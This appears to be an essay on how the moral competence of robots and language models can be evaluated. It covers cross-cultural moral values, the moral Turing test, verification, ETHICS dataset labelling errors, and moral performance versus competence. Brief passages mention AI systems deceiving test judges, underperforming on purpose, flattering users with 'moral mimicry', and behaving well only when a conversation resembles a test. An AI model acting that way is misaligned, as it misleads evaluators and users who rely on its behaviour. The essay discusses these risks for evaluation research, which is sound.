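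Smith and Kurzban described an experiment on fairness in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the payment in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Both valued fairness, but each preferred the version that paid them more. Disagreements like this don't depend on culture, so evaluators could not remove them by writing a separate test for each society.

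### When cooperative values conflict

The readers could record whether people in a society approved of a behaviour, but not how strongly they approved or which value they put first. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. In some places, people had an overwhelming obligation to take revenge, while in others the wish to keep the group together outweighed it. Apart from Chuuk, Curry and colleagues found 18 examples of conflict between the seven values, half of them between family and group.

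Tests of robots need to include conflicts like these, because easier questions, such as whether a robot should help its owner's family when nobody else would suffer, don't reveal much. If a robot's owner asks it to give his brother's firm an advantage in a village contract, whether people expect it to agree may depend on whether they put family or the village first. The philosopher David Wong concluded in his comment on the article that some serious conflicts between values may have no single correct resolution, so he thinks pluralism may be more defensible than strict universalism or extreme relativism.

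*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar mix of agreement and variation in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same everywhere, but its strength varied substantially between countries. An evaluator could perhaps use one answer key worldwide for questions about which of two sacrifices is worse, but not for questions about whether a particular sacrifice is acceptable.

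### Later tests of the theory

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the ethnographic test to 256 societies. They listed words for each value, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "gallant" for heroism, and calculated how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs. They concluded that most of the seven values are present in most societies, with only minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living.

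The program was much less accurate than the human readers. Among the paragraphs that people had already read, it identified 579 about family values. The readers had identified 138, and the program found 110 of those. It also found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while the readers found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are. They argue that the error is probably about the same for the other 196 societies, because the words appear there about as often. If so, the other 196 societies resemble the original 60, but the study does not independently confirm the readers' figures.

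Their examples are more informative about how people apply the values. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid and do not like to accept a favour without returning it. Another reported that the Navajo give help freely and recognise no moral obligation to reciprocate. A Navajo man told him, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." A robot that carefully returned every favour would behave well by the first account but might seem calculating by the second. Trained observers can disagree about what reciprocity requires in a single society, so a test designer who relies on one of them may get the answer key wrong.

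Alfano and colleagues also found apparent counterexamples. An ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting, regard proud and violent-tempered men as misfits, and admire healers. Pashtun adults encourage children to steal from other houses and from each other, and consider a successful theft a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between the seven values rather than rejection of any of them. This is plausible for the Pashtun, since stealing takes courage, but less convincing for the !Kung, because it is unclear which other value competes with bravery there. The !Kung may, however, admire kinds of courage other than aggression.

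Other researchers have used questionnaires. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* examines a Persian version of one and notes that few studies have tested the theory outside the country where it originated. *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil* compared 223 Brazilians with the original American sample. The questions about what is relevant to morality worked well and measured the same thing in both countries, but the paper reports only acceptable reliability for the questions that ask for moral judgements. This difference may be technical, but it would be expected if people agree more readily about which considerations matter than about what to do.

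*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* argues that even a single person's general values poorly predict that person's particular acts. It defines general moral values as ideals that guide judgement across situations. Therefore, an evaluator who knew that a designer and a user both value loyalty would not know whether they want the same robot.

### Cooperation that depends on a role

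What counts as cooperation also varies between relationships in the same society. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. If the chatbot's job is to screen people for mental health problems, this reply looks like a programming error or a bad design decision. If it is a maths tutor or a financial adviser, the same reply might be a sensible way to keep the conversation within its purpose.

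Earp and colleagues attribute such differences to what partners in a relationship expect of each other. They distinguish four cooperative functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Friends are supposed to look after each other's needs, for example, while a buyer and a seller exchange benefits. Norms can also differ for the two sides of one relationship. A boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way around.

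Earp and colleagues do not assume that the same norms should apply when a machine takes over one of these roles. AI systems probably have no conscious experience, and they do not get tired. A friend who stays up all night with a man in distress gives up her sleep, so he may feel he owes her something. A chatbot gives up nothing, so it is less clear whether he could owe it anything or whether the exchange is reciprocal. Earp and colleagues also point out that the company providing an AI system stands between the system and its user and influences their interaction. A companion program that encourages a lonely man to keep talking might be cooperating with him, with the company that charges him monthly, or with both.

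To score a chatbot's reply, an evaluator must therefore know the chatbot's role and whose idea of that role to use. Where students expect a teacher to correct them bluntly, a gentle tutor may seem not to take its job seriously. The evidence that people everywhere value cooperation is fairly good, so the objection that this is a false universal mostly fails. The objection is mostly right, however, about evaluators who apply a single standard for what cooperation requires.

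### Privacy

The study of 60 societies contains little about privacy. Curry and colleagues had no category for it, but their codebook lists not trespassing and respecting people's homes and personal space as examples of respect for property. Approval of respect for property was more widespread than approval of any other behaviour they studied. However, neighbours who never enter a house uninvited may still know what happens inside and see nothing wrong with telling others. Kahn and colleagues rely on an earlier publication by two of them for the claim that privacy exists in some form across cultures.

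Scholars of intercultural information ethics, who study how different traditions think about information technology, have compared those traditions' reasons for valuing privacy. Western philosophers often justify privacy on the grounds that individuals are autonomous and should control what others know about them. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom starts instead from the Buddhist teaching that the self has no independent existence, which implies that privacy cannot ultimately be something a self owns. He still defends privacy because it is useful to people who live together and because those who violate it typically act out of greed, hatred or delusion, which Buddhists try to overcome.

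Hongladarom would presumably agree with a Western philosopher that nobody should sell Louis's medical records, but they might disagree about the laboratory robot that reads the staff's email without passing anything on to a human. If privacy is control over information, the robot has already taken some control from Fred. If violating privacy is wrong because of the greed or hatred behind it, the robot may not have done anything wrong, since it presumably feels neither, and the evaluator should examine the motives of whoever installed it.

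Other accounts describe privacy as less important. Makoto Nakada and Takanori Tamura describe a conflict in Japan between an older ideal of denying the self and a modern idea of privacy, for which Japanese uses a word borrowed from English. Lü Yao-huai writes that the Chinese word for privacy long suggested a shameful secret, and that Chinese people began to see privacy as worth protecting only in recent decades. He also writes that they value it mainly for its benefits, not as good in itself. These are scholars' interpretations of large and varied societies, and individuals in them may care about privacy as much as people elsewhere do.

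The Confucian tradition has a strong norm of confidentiality that does not depend on individual control. Wong mentions that Confucius said a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. This gives a father some protection from outsiders, but no obvious right to keep secrets from his son. By this norm, Louis's robot should perhaps hide his falls from the neighbours and tell his sons about them. Wong adds that the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should do what is right rather than follow his father when the two conflict. So someone who asked for a robot with Confucian values would still have to choose between Confucius's view and Xunzi's.

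Different justifications may appeal to people in different places. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* measured how individualistic people's morality is and found that societies' averages ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. The scale did not measure privacy, but people with a more individualistic morality seem more likely to accept a justification based on individual control. Norms also changed over 20 years, so an answer key that is right when a company builds a robot might be out of date while the robot is still in use.

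The critics are right about any privacy test that treats individual control as the only reason for privacy, or treats family members as outsiders. Their argument is weaker if they suggest that people in Asian societies do not value privacy, since Hongladarom defends privacy in Buddhist terms and the story of the sheep depends on keeping a secret.

### Accountability

Kahn and colleagues describe accountability as applying to individuals of sound mind. In many societies, people are also accountable for what their relatives do. The codebook that Curry and colleagues used lists responsibility for a family member's behaviour among its examples of helping kin, and has a similar entry for members of one's group. Curry and colleagues also cite a survey of 168 societies, which found that people considered revenge by a kin group legitimate in 90 and morally obligatory in 38. Under such a norm, a man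 may have to answer for a killing that his cousin committed without his knowledge.

This affects how researchers should interpret answers about robots. Suppose a household robot injures a neighbour, and a participant says that the household must answer for it and that the robot is not to blame. A researcher might conclude that she sees the robot as a mere machine, even though she would say the same if the family's son had done it. Holding households responsible also partly addresses Kneer's worry that people who blame robots may let the humans off, because the owners remain responsible, though the manufacturer may not.

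*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* considers the opposite case, in which a robot blames a human. It starts from studies suggesting that the way a talking robot responds when someone breaks a norm influences which norms people share. If a man asks his robot to tell the nurse that he has taken his pills when he has not, and the robot politely changes the subject, he may conclude that such lies don't matter much. The paper therefore argues that a morally competent robot must be willing to object, and to rebuke the person in terms that blame him, even if this is impolite.

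The paper makes a Confucian argument that people cultivate virtue partly through how others respond to them, so a robot that rebukes its human teammates can help them reflect and become better people. It describes the result as a flourishing "moral ecology" of interaction between humans and robots, and proposes the ability to rebuke as one criterion for assessing artificial moral agency.

Accounts centred on individual blame treat it as a judgement about whether someone did wrong, could have acted otherwise, and deserves the blame. On the Confucian account, a rebuke is meant more to improve the person who receives it than to judge a past act. The difference affects who may blame whom. People who think of blame as a judgement may feel that a robot has no right to blame them if nobody can hold it accountable in return. The robot's lack of accountability matters less if the purpose is to improve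 them, just as a proverb can change a reader's behaviour although nobody can hold it accountable.

The proverb also reveals a weakness in the criterion, because a rebuke may do people good without coming from a moral agent. A designer could program a robot to play a stern recording when it recognises a request to lie, and the robot would then have the ability the paper requires, at least for that request. The ability to rebuke is therefore better evidence that a robot can help its users develop morally than that it is a moral agent.

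It is also uncertain how much robots can influence people. Boyoung Kim and colleagues gave participants a chance to cheat in a die-rolling game. Beforehand, a human or a small humanoid robot called NAO advised some of them to be honest, drawing on duty-based ethics, virtue ethics or Confucian role ethics. Confucian advice could reduce cheating when a human gave it, but none of the robot's advice was effective. This counts against assuming that a talking robot has much moral authority, though it does not refute the case for rebukes, because people may respond differently to blame than to general advice. In another experiment, Ruchen Wen and colleagues found signs that a robot's moral language about people's roles may work better if people also do reflection exercises.

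The Confucian account leaves room for limits on who may blame whom, and how. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents and to remain respectful if the parents do not listen. A robot in the role of a junior household member might then have a duty to correct the grandfather gently, even if it could rebuke a teammate sharply. An evaluator who marks every blunt rebuke as morally competent, or every one as rude, would misjudge one of these cases.

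All of this is compatible with the claim that people everywhere hold someone accountable for wrongdoing, and even kin revenge supports that claim. But cultures do not all assume that the right person to hold accountable is the one who acted, or that the purpose of blame is to give people what they deserve.

### Intrinsic moral value

Kahn and colleagues say that people's moral judgements across cultures rest partly on care for other people, even where people do not express it as human rights. Few critics would object to that. People disagree much more about whether anything other than a human being matters for its own sake, and this disagreement does not simply follow national borders.

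*Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) examined this question for nature, using surveys of 7,443 students and nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people. At least 25% of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. Country characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in how much moral worth participants attributed. Attitudes to nature may not predict attitudes to robots, but the result is a reason not to assume that each country has its own view of what matters morally.

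Japan is the country most often said to have its own view of robots. One common explanation is techno-animism, the belief that technology can have a spirit. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit natural things such as trees and rocks, and some writers extend this to manufactured objects. The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots share in the Buddha-nature. In 2015 a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo began holding funerals for broken AIBO robot dogs, with priests chanting in front of rows of them.

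Ceremonies such as these AIBO funerals show that people can owe an object respect or gratitude, which is more than most Western accounts allow. They don't show that people thought AIBO had a right to continued existence, since technicians took the dogs apart for spare parts afterwards. Japanese temples and shrines also hold ceremonies to thank worn-out sewing needles for their work, and someone can honour a needle in this way without believing that it would have been wrong to break it.

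Surveys also contradict the stereotype that the Japanese love robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes towards robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for the robot dog AIBO and the rest from universities, so the sample does not represent any of the seven countries. MacDorman and two other colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using direct questions and tests of how quickly people associate words and images. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans and weapons more strongly with robots.

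Neither survey measured intrinsic value, because liking something differs from thinking it matters morally. A man may hate snakes and still think it wrong to torture one, or love his car and think he owes it nothing morally. A 2025 study by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues comes closer by examining how people treat artificial agents in economic games. Participants could cooperate with a partner or exploit the partner's cooperation. Americans exploited artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while Japanese participants treated the two alike. This supports part of the stereotype after all, but it does not show that a belief in spirits is the reason. People who feel uncomfortable exploiting any cooperative partner would behave the same way.

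The benchmark of intrinsic moral value leaves open whether robots have such value and whether people in all societies will agree about it. Its alien scenario leaves people out so that an owner's wishes cannot affect the answer. But if a robot matters because of its life among people, this also removes the reason for valuing it. A seamstress, for example, may honour her needle because it served her for years, and accounts of personhood from the African tradition of Ubuntu give relationships with other people a central place. Someone might refuse to have her late mother's care robot scrapped, yet not object to aliens crushing a robot that nobody had ever known. The researchers would then record that she gave robots no value of their own.

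## Conformity: tests that score agreement with human judgement

After choosing whose standard to use, an evaluator still has to decide what meeting it shows about a machine. Imagine two programs that advise a nursing service on whether to tell relatives about a patient's fall. The first is a lookup table that pairs 10,000 written descriptions of falls with the answers a panel of nurses gave. The second works out who is in danger, what the patient has asked for and who will have to provide extra care, then weighs these considerations to reach a verdict. Both programs give the same answers on the 10,000 descriptions.

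Both conform to the nurses' judgements to exactly the same degree, so a test that counts matching answers must give them the same score.

Whether an act is done for a moral reason depends on what produces it. The second program advises silence because its calculation takes into account the patient's request for it. If the table's makers had stored a description without the request, the table would also give a different answer for it, but only because the nurses considered the request when they answered. Nothing in the table represents a request or a danger. The second program may not care about the patient, so one can still doubt that it acts for *moral* reasons, but it at least responds to the facts that make silence right or wrong.

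Moral competence is a lasting ability, so a competent nurse can still act out of spite on a bad day, and a thoughtless one can occasionally do the right thing for the right reason. Competence also has to extend to unfamiliar cases, which gives evaluators a way to tell the programs apart. If 30 yes-or-no facts can matter to a decision, they can combine in 2<sup>30</sup> ways, or more than a billion, and no panel of nurses will answer that many questions. A program that does well on new cases is therefore probably not a lookup table, but it may still not be weighing reasons. It might have learned only that nurses usually want the family told when a description mentions stairs, and still be right most of the time.

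### What moral competence consists of

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz divided this ability into parts in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015). They list five elements:

- a system of norms, including a sense of which norms apply where
- a moral vocabulary for representing norms and talking about them
- moral cognition and affect, which cover noticing that someone has broken a norm and judging how much blame they deserve
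- moral decision making and action
- moral communication, such as criticising others and explaining or excusing one's own conduct

One of their examples shows how much the third element requires. Sharon took a T-shirt out of a store without paying. About 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, no doubt remains. If they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they should conclude that it was an accident. A robot would have to revise its judgement in the same way, although the norm against stealing is the same in both versions. Paired cases like these make a better test than unrelated questions because a program that has only learned to associate "without paying" with "wrong" will get one right and judge the other too harshly.

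Malle and Scheutz separate moral competence from moral agency, and they allow that a machine could have some elements of moral competence without the others. Young children, for instance, can recognise many violations of norms but have trouble including norms in their own plans. A robot might similarly be good at monitoring other people's conduct but poor at making decisions.

They also state that competent moral action takes decision making, "not just imitating norm-conforming behavior". The lookup table shows none of the signs of decision making: representing the problem, looking for relevant information, weighing values and probabilities, and settling on an action that it can still revise. The table also doesn't learn from blame. A robot should, because blaming it is pointless if the blame cannot affect its next choice.

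Malle and Scheutz's framework still leaves some room for imitation. They set aside what "true" moral competence is and list what ordinary people expect of one another. Much of their article is about which features might convince people that a robot has each of the five elements. On caring, they write that a robot's actions will count for more than the internal structure behind them. A designer could read this as advice on making a robot look convincing. The five elements are more useful as a list of abilities that evaluators should test separately than as a prediction of what will persuade the robot's owner.

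### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Fifty years later Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game to ethics. Their proposal, which Stahl quotes in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), restricts the conversation to morality and counts the machine as a moral agent if human interrogators cannot identify it more accurately than chance.

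Allen and his co-authors wanted to avoid disagreements about ethical standards, and their test has no answer key to dispute. But the interrogators still judge by their own standards. If a man from Bhubaneswar was horrified that someone had a haircut while in mourning, an interrogator from Chicago's Hyde Park who didn't know the custom might take him for a faulty program. A machine that talked like a Chicago graduate would then have an advantage over him.

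The pass mark is also odd because it depends on the number of conversations. With 100 conversations, interrogators would have to be right in at least 59 to beat chance at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. With 1,000, they would need only 527. A machine that interrogators identify 55% of the time will therefore probably pass the smaller test and fail the larger one.

Allen and his co-authors noticed that interrogators might also recognise a machine because it behaves better than people do. They therefore suggested a comparative moral Turing test. Judges read about pairs of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, without details that would identify the agents, and say which agent is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than the human. A machine that behaves better than people passes this version,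 but so does a mediocre one whose makers compare it with dishonest people, because the standard is the conduct of whichever people are in the sample.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The participants first rated the evaluations without knowing their source, and considered the model's reasoning superior on almost all dimensions. When they then had to guess the source of each evaluation, they did significantly better than chance. GPT-4 thus failed the original kind of test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised the model's evaluations because they seemed better than the human ones.

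GPT-4 would presumably have done well if participants had been asked which evaluation was worse. But they were rating passages of text, and people can prefer a passage because it is clear, calm and well organised. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from such models, and if they are right, high public ratings partly measure that risk.

Several critics object that talk is the wrong thing to test. Stahl argues that a computer that passed would have convinced an observer that it can reason, which would be little evidence that it acts morally. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, likewise argue that morality is mainly about what agents do and that skill in discussing it is irrelevant. Their objection applies less to the comparative version, where judges assess actions, although the judges know these actions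 only from descriptions.

Stahl also predicted that no computer would pass any time soon. Judging whether someone did wrong by pushing an old lady off the sidewalk requires knowing which facts matter, such as whether a reckless skater was coming towards her or whether she had asked for the push. He thought computers could not pick out the relevant facts because they process data without grasping its meaning. Language models now discuss such cases fluently, so the prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2004. Stahl could still deny that fluent discussion shows a grasp of meaning, but he could then no longer use the test to settle the matter.

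The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024). He treats passing as sufficient for acting morally but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still act morally. He returned to the subject in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025), after the philosopher Diane Proudfoot had published a response. His position avoids the complaint that many decent people would fail. It is plausible if acting morally means doing what morality requires, but harder to accept if it means doing so for the right reasons. Passing is better evidence that a machine acts for reasons than a score on stored questions, because no lookup table could keep up an open-ended conversation. But a program much more sophisticated than a table could still be saying whatever usually satisfies an interrogator.

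### Verification of a transparent design

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject imitation as the basis for evaluating machines, even when the test uses scenarios of morally accountable action. They object that a program can win such tests by deceiving the judge, for example by inventing a childhood or describing a guilty conscience it does not have. A program can also pass with inadequate reasoning if its answers look right. And a machine may have to perform below its abilities to seem human. A hospital robot that can tell within a second which of 40 patients needs help first would do better in an imitation game if it hesitated.

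They propose verification instead. Designers make the system's decision making transparent, represent its norms explicitly, and ensure that its reasoning reliably indicates how it will behave. Suppose a care robot has a rule to keep a patient's falls private unless the patient has been on the floor for ten minutes. An inspector can read the rule, find where it takes effect in the program, and check that no other instruction overrides it. Sometimes engineers can prove mathematically that a program will never stay silent after detecting a helpless patient in any state their model allows. Such a proof covers all of the roughly one billion combinations of 30 true-or-false facts without anyone testing each one.

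Verification also checks conformity, but to stated norms. It improves on the imitation game because it examines whether the process follows those norms, so it can expose a program that reaches the right answers through a bad process. An inspector would find that the nursing service's lookup table contains no norms. But verification cannot establish that the norms are good, that ten minutes is the right time to wait, or that the robot cares about the patient. Its guarantees also depend on the engineers' model of the world. If the robot's camera mistakes a man on the floor for a rolled-up carpet, the program will call nobody even though it follows its rule correctly.

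The approach suits programs with explicit rules. A language model has no list of norms for an inspector to read, because its behaviour results from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Its developers may give it written principles, but they cannot look up whether it follows them. Requiring verification in Arnold and Scheutz's sense would mean keeping such models out of moral decisions, or letting them act only through a simpler program that engineers can check.

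### The public, experts or the law

Every one of these tests needs somebody's judgement to compare the machine with, and the usual candidates are the public, experts and the law.

The largest attempt to consult the public was the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car that could not stop in time and chose who should die. The dilemmas varied features such as the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, which let the researchers estimate how much each mattered. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People preferred to spare the young over the old, the fit over the large, and those of higher status over those of lower status. Countries fell into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster.

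Awad and colleagues hoped that the results could contribute to global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics. The data are a remarkable record of what people click on, although the participants were volunteers with internet access and did not represent their countries. They would be a terrible scoring key, because a car that conformed to them would run over a homeless man to save an executive. A German government ethics commission had already concluded in 2017 that a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. The public and the experts thus gave opposite answers, and collecting another 40 million decisions would not have resolved the disagreement.

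Expert judgement has its own difficulties, as an audit of the ETHICS dataset illustrates. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS to test language models, using labels from paid online workers. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled random samples of 100 prompts from each of the three categories named after moral theories (*Is ETHICS about ethics?*, 2024). The utilitarianism prompts come in pairs, and the task is to say which scenario is more pleasant. The two philosophers disagreed with the recorded answer for 19% of the pairs.

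If they are right, a model that judged every pair correctly would score only 81% on the sample, and a model that scored 95% would have to reproduce many of the workers' mistakes. Because the sample has only 100 pairs, the error rate for the whole category could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%.

They also found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts in their samples needed more context before anyone could answer them properly. Another 18% of the deontology prompts required no ethical reasoning, because a model could get them right just by knowing what is physically impossible. They noted too that asking which scenario is more pleasant tests only hedonist utilitarianism, and many utilitarians think other things matter besides pleasure and pain.

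Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that the dataset misrepresents the theories. ETHICS treats deontology as a matter of rules and virtue ethics as a matter of character traits, but any plausible theory addresses both. Rule utilitarians, for example, also tell people to follow rules, but choose those rules by their consequences. A model can therefore answer the deontology questions correctly while reasoning as a utilitarian, or without reasoning from any theory.

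The audit is convincing about missing context and irrelevant questions, which a reader can check without being a philosopher. It is less conclusive about the 19%, because philosophers are not specially trained to judge which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Experts also disagree among themselves. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines, and two philosophers and a computer scientist decided which type of ethical theory each one used. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not agree about four of the papers and labelled them "Ambiguous". Specialists who disagree about which theory a program contains are unlikely to be unanimous about what it ought to do.

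The law has the advantage that someone with authority has written it down. A nursing service has to follow the rules on medical confidentiality, so its evaluators have good reason to test whether a machine follows them too. But the law permits a lot of bad conduct. A companion robot could lie to a widow about what her children think of her and ruin her last years without breaking any law.

Some researchers conclude that machines should not act autonomously where people have not agreed on the most ethical course. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a decision with moral consequences. Keeping autonomous cars off the road until everyone agrees on how they should handle unavoidable accidents would allow many ordinary accidents that the cars could prevent. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that banning the machines would not encourage the discussion that might produce agreement.

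The choice of judge also makes little difference in mundane cases. The public, ethicists and courts all agree that a care robot should not empty its owner's bank account or tell him to skip his heart medicine, and most of what a robot does is at least as uncontroversial. But it is hard to know in advance which cases are mundane. People elsewhere may object to a haircut that seems mundane in Chicago, and judges may disagree about how a robot should respond to a fall, even though falls are common in care homes.

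### Moral performance and moral competence in language models

The difference between the two nursing programs also appears in work on language models, under other names. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Tests that look only at outputs face what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

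The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. Moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, including some that are not moral, and one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If a person gives a Kantian answer one day and a utilitarian one the next, we suspect confusion or a change of mind, but a model may switch because the question was worded differently.

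Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test competence by changing both the questions and the marking. They found that existing tests score verdicts instead of reasoning, rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information, and rely too much on ready-made scenarios that point out the morally relevant features. Their method assesses five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, giving moral reasons for them, combining them into a coherent judgement, and recognising gaps in the information. They compared models with professional philosophers and with non-experts. On the usual scenarios, the models generally did better than the non-experts. When the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse.

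We would expect this reversal if the usual scenarios already single out some of the relevant details for the model. Real life is more like the harder scenarios, because when a patient spends twenty minutes describing his morning to a care robot, nobody tells the robot that the important sentence is the one about feeling dizzy.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that recent papers have overstated the evidence against the models, partly because open-ended questions do not draw out everything a model can say about a case. Frontier models wrote rubrics, which list what a good moral analysis of a case should cover, and the paper compares these with rubrics that people had written for the same cases. The models' rubrics captured 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human ones.

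That is good evidence that the models can identify what people consider relevant, and that earlier tests had underestimated this ability. But the result still measures agreement with human judgement. A model could list every consideration on the human rubric and then fail to use half of them when it gives advice. The percentage also does not show whether the missing 11% to 17% were trivial or decisive.

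Other researchers look for consistency. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of model abilities, separates moral judgement from moral motivation, which it defines as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs. Earlier studies suggest this is worth testing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements, which they called moral hypocrisy. It also cites a 2022 study by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

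Moral mimicry is a problem for tests that score agreement. A model that gives conservatives conservative reasons and liberals liberal ones will get high marks from both, and so conform better than a model with settled views. It would accommodate a bully just as readily, so this behaviour is not respect for different outlooks, though it might look like it. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence about current ones, but evaluators still have to rule out mimicry.

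*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to avoid the human baseline and test structural conditions that a competent agent's judgements should meet whatever its values are. One candidate is transitivity, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses as a test of moral competence. If a model ranks privacy above safety and safety above honesty, it should rank privacy above honesty. If it ranked honesty above privacy, its ranking would be circular, and its advice could depend on which two values a user mentioned first.

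A model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers have to state the condition in terms of probabilities. In one standard version, a model that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also choose A over C at least half the time.

A structural test does not assume which values are correct, so it is less open to the charge of parochialism than most scored datasets. But it is easy to pass. A program that ranked values alphabetically would pass, because alphabetical order is transitive. The test may also be too strict for someone who agrees with Isaiah Berlin that no common measure ranks our values, and who has good reasons to put privacy before safety in one case and after it in another. A model therefore needs further examination whether it passes or fails.

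*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Karami et al., 2025) shows that a simple linear method can identify which moral foundation a text involves, such as care or authority, from a model's internal activity. So language models, unlike the lookup table, have something inside them that corresponds to moral categories. That does not establish that the categories influence what a model says or does.

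### The "as if" objection

Many designers would consider all this more than they need. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, the latter one of the inventors of the moral Turing test, argued in *Moral Machines* that builders should aim first at functional morality. They thought that, for practical purposes, a machine only needs to behave as someone who makes ethical decisions would. Critics call this the "as if" approach, and object that reproducing the effects of ethical decisions is not enough even for functional morality.

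A designer who extracts patterns from people's judgements and builds them into a machine assumes that the patterns are enough to determine what the machine should do. But a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against it in another. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a driver injures a woman and makes amends by visiting her in hospital and paying for special care. If his real aim is to seduce her away from her partner, the visits and payments no longer count in his favour, and spending more makes his conduct look worse. A machine that has learned to rate paying for a victim's care as good will get this case wrong. Its designers can add an exception for seducers, but then they need another for the man who pays only to avoid a lawsuit, and they have no reason to expect the list of exceptions to end.

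A machine trained on ordinary people's judgements will learn their faults, such as the preference for saving executives. Parents who want a good child show her exceptionally good people so that she learns what is worth aiming at, rather than just teaching her to act as most people do.

The objection also relies on Jürgen Habermas's account of moral discussion, in which people arrive at valid norms by giving each other reasons and asking whether everyone affected could accept a proposed norm. Moral competence then means being able to take part in this process, and someone who only follows the resulting norms lacks it. We trust people partly because they can justify what they do, so on this view a machine that cannot justify its actions will not be trustworthy, even though functional morality was meant to make machines trustworthy.

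Like LaCroix and Luccioni, critics of the "as if" approach accuse designers of assuming a contested theory of moral facts. The argument from Dancy is better because it does not depend on any view about moral facts. It also adds to LaCroix and Luccioni's long-tail argument, since even a familiar feature can count differently in a new situation.

For safe deployment, reliable conformity may be all that matters. Few passengers would exchange a pilot who lands safely every time for a less reliable one with nobler motives, and nobody asks whether an infusion pump has a justification for stopping at the maximum dose. If trustworthiness is the goal, a long record of correct behaviour under realistic conditions is a good reason for trust.

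But a good record, like a passed driving test, tells us less about a machine than about a person. A model that behaves well only when a conversation resembles a test can have an excellent record until it is deployed. The machine's reasons therefore matter to safety, even for someone who doesn't care about moral worth, because they are evidence of what it will do in untested cases.

A high conformity score therefore justifies more trust in a machine when its task is narrow. A companion robot that talks to a lonely man about anything he likes will soon meet a situation that no evaluator imagined, so a high score on stored questions is a poor reason to leave it alone with him. The nursing service has a narrower task. It could reasonably choose the lookup table over the program that weighs reasons, because an inspector can read every entry, provided that a nurse decides whenever a fall does not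 match one of the 10,000 descriptions.

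## Personhood: capacities, relationships and conferred status

Critics who say that passing a moral test shows conformity and not personhood need some idea of what personhood is. A nursing service can choose a program to advise it about falls without deciding whether the program is a person. Philosophers have offered three kinds of account of personhood, based on capacities, relationships and conferred status.

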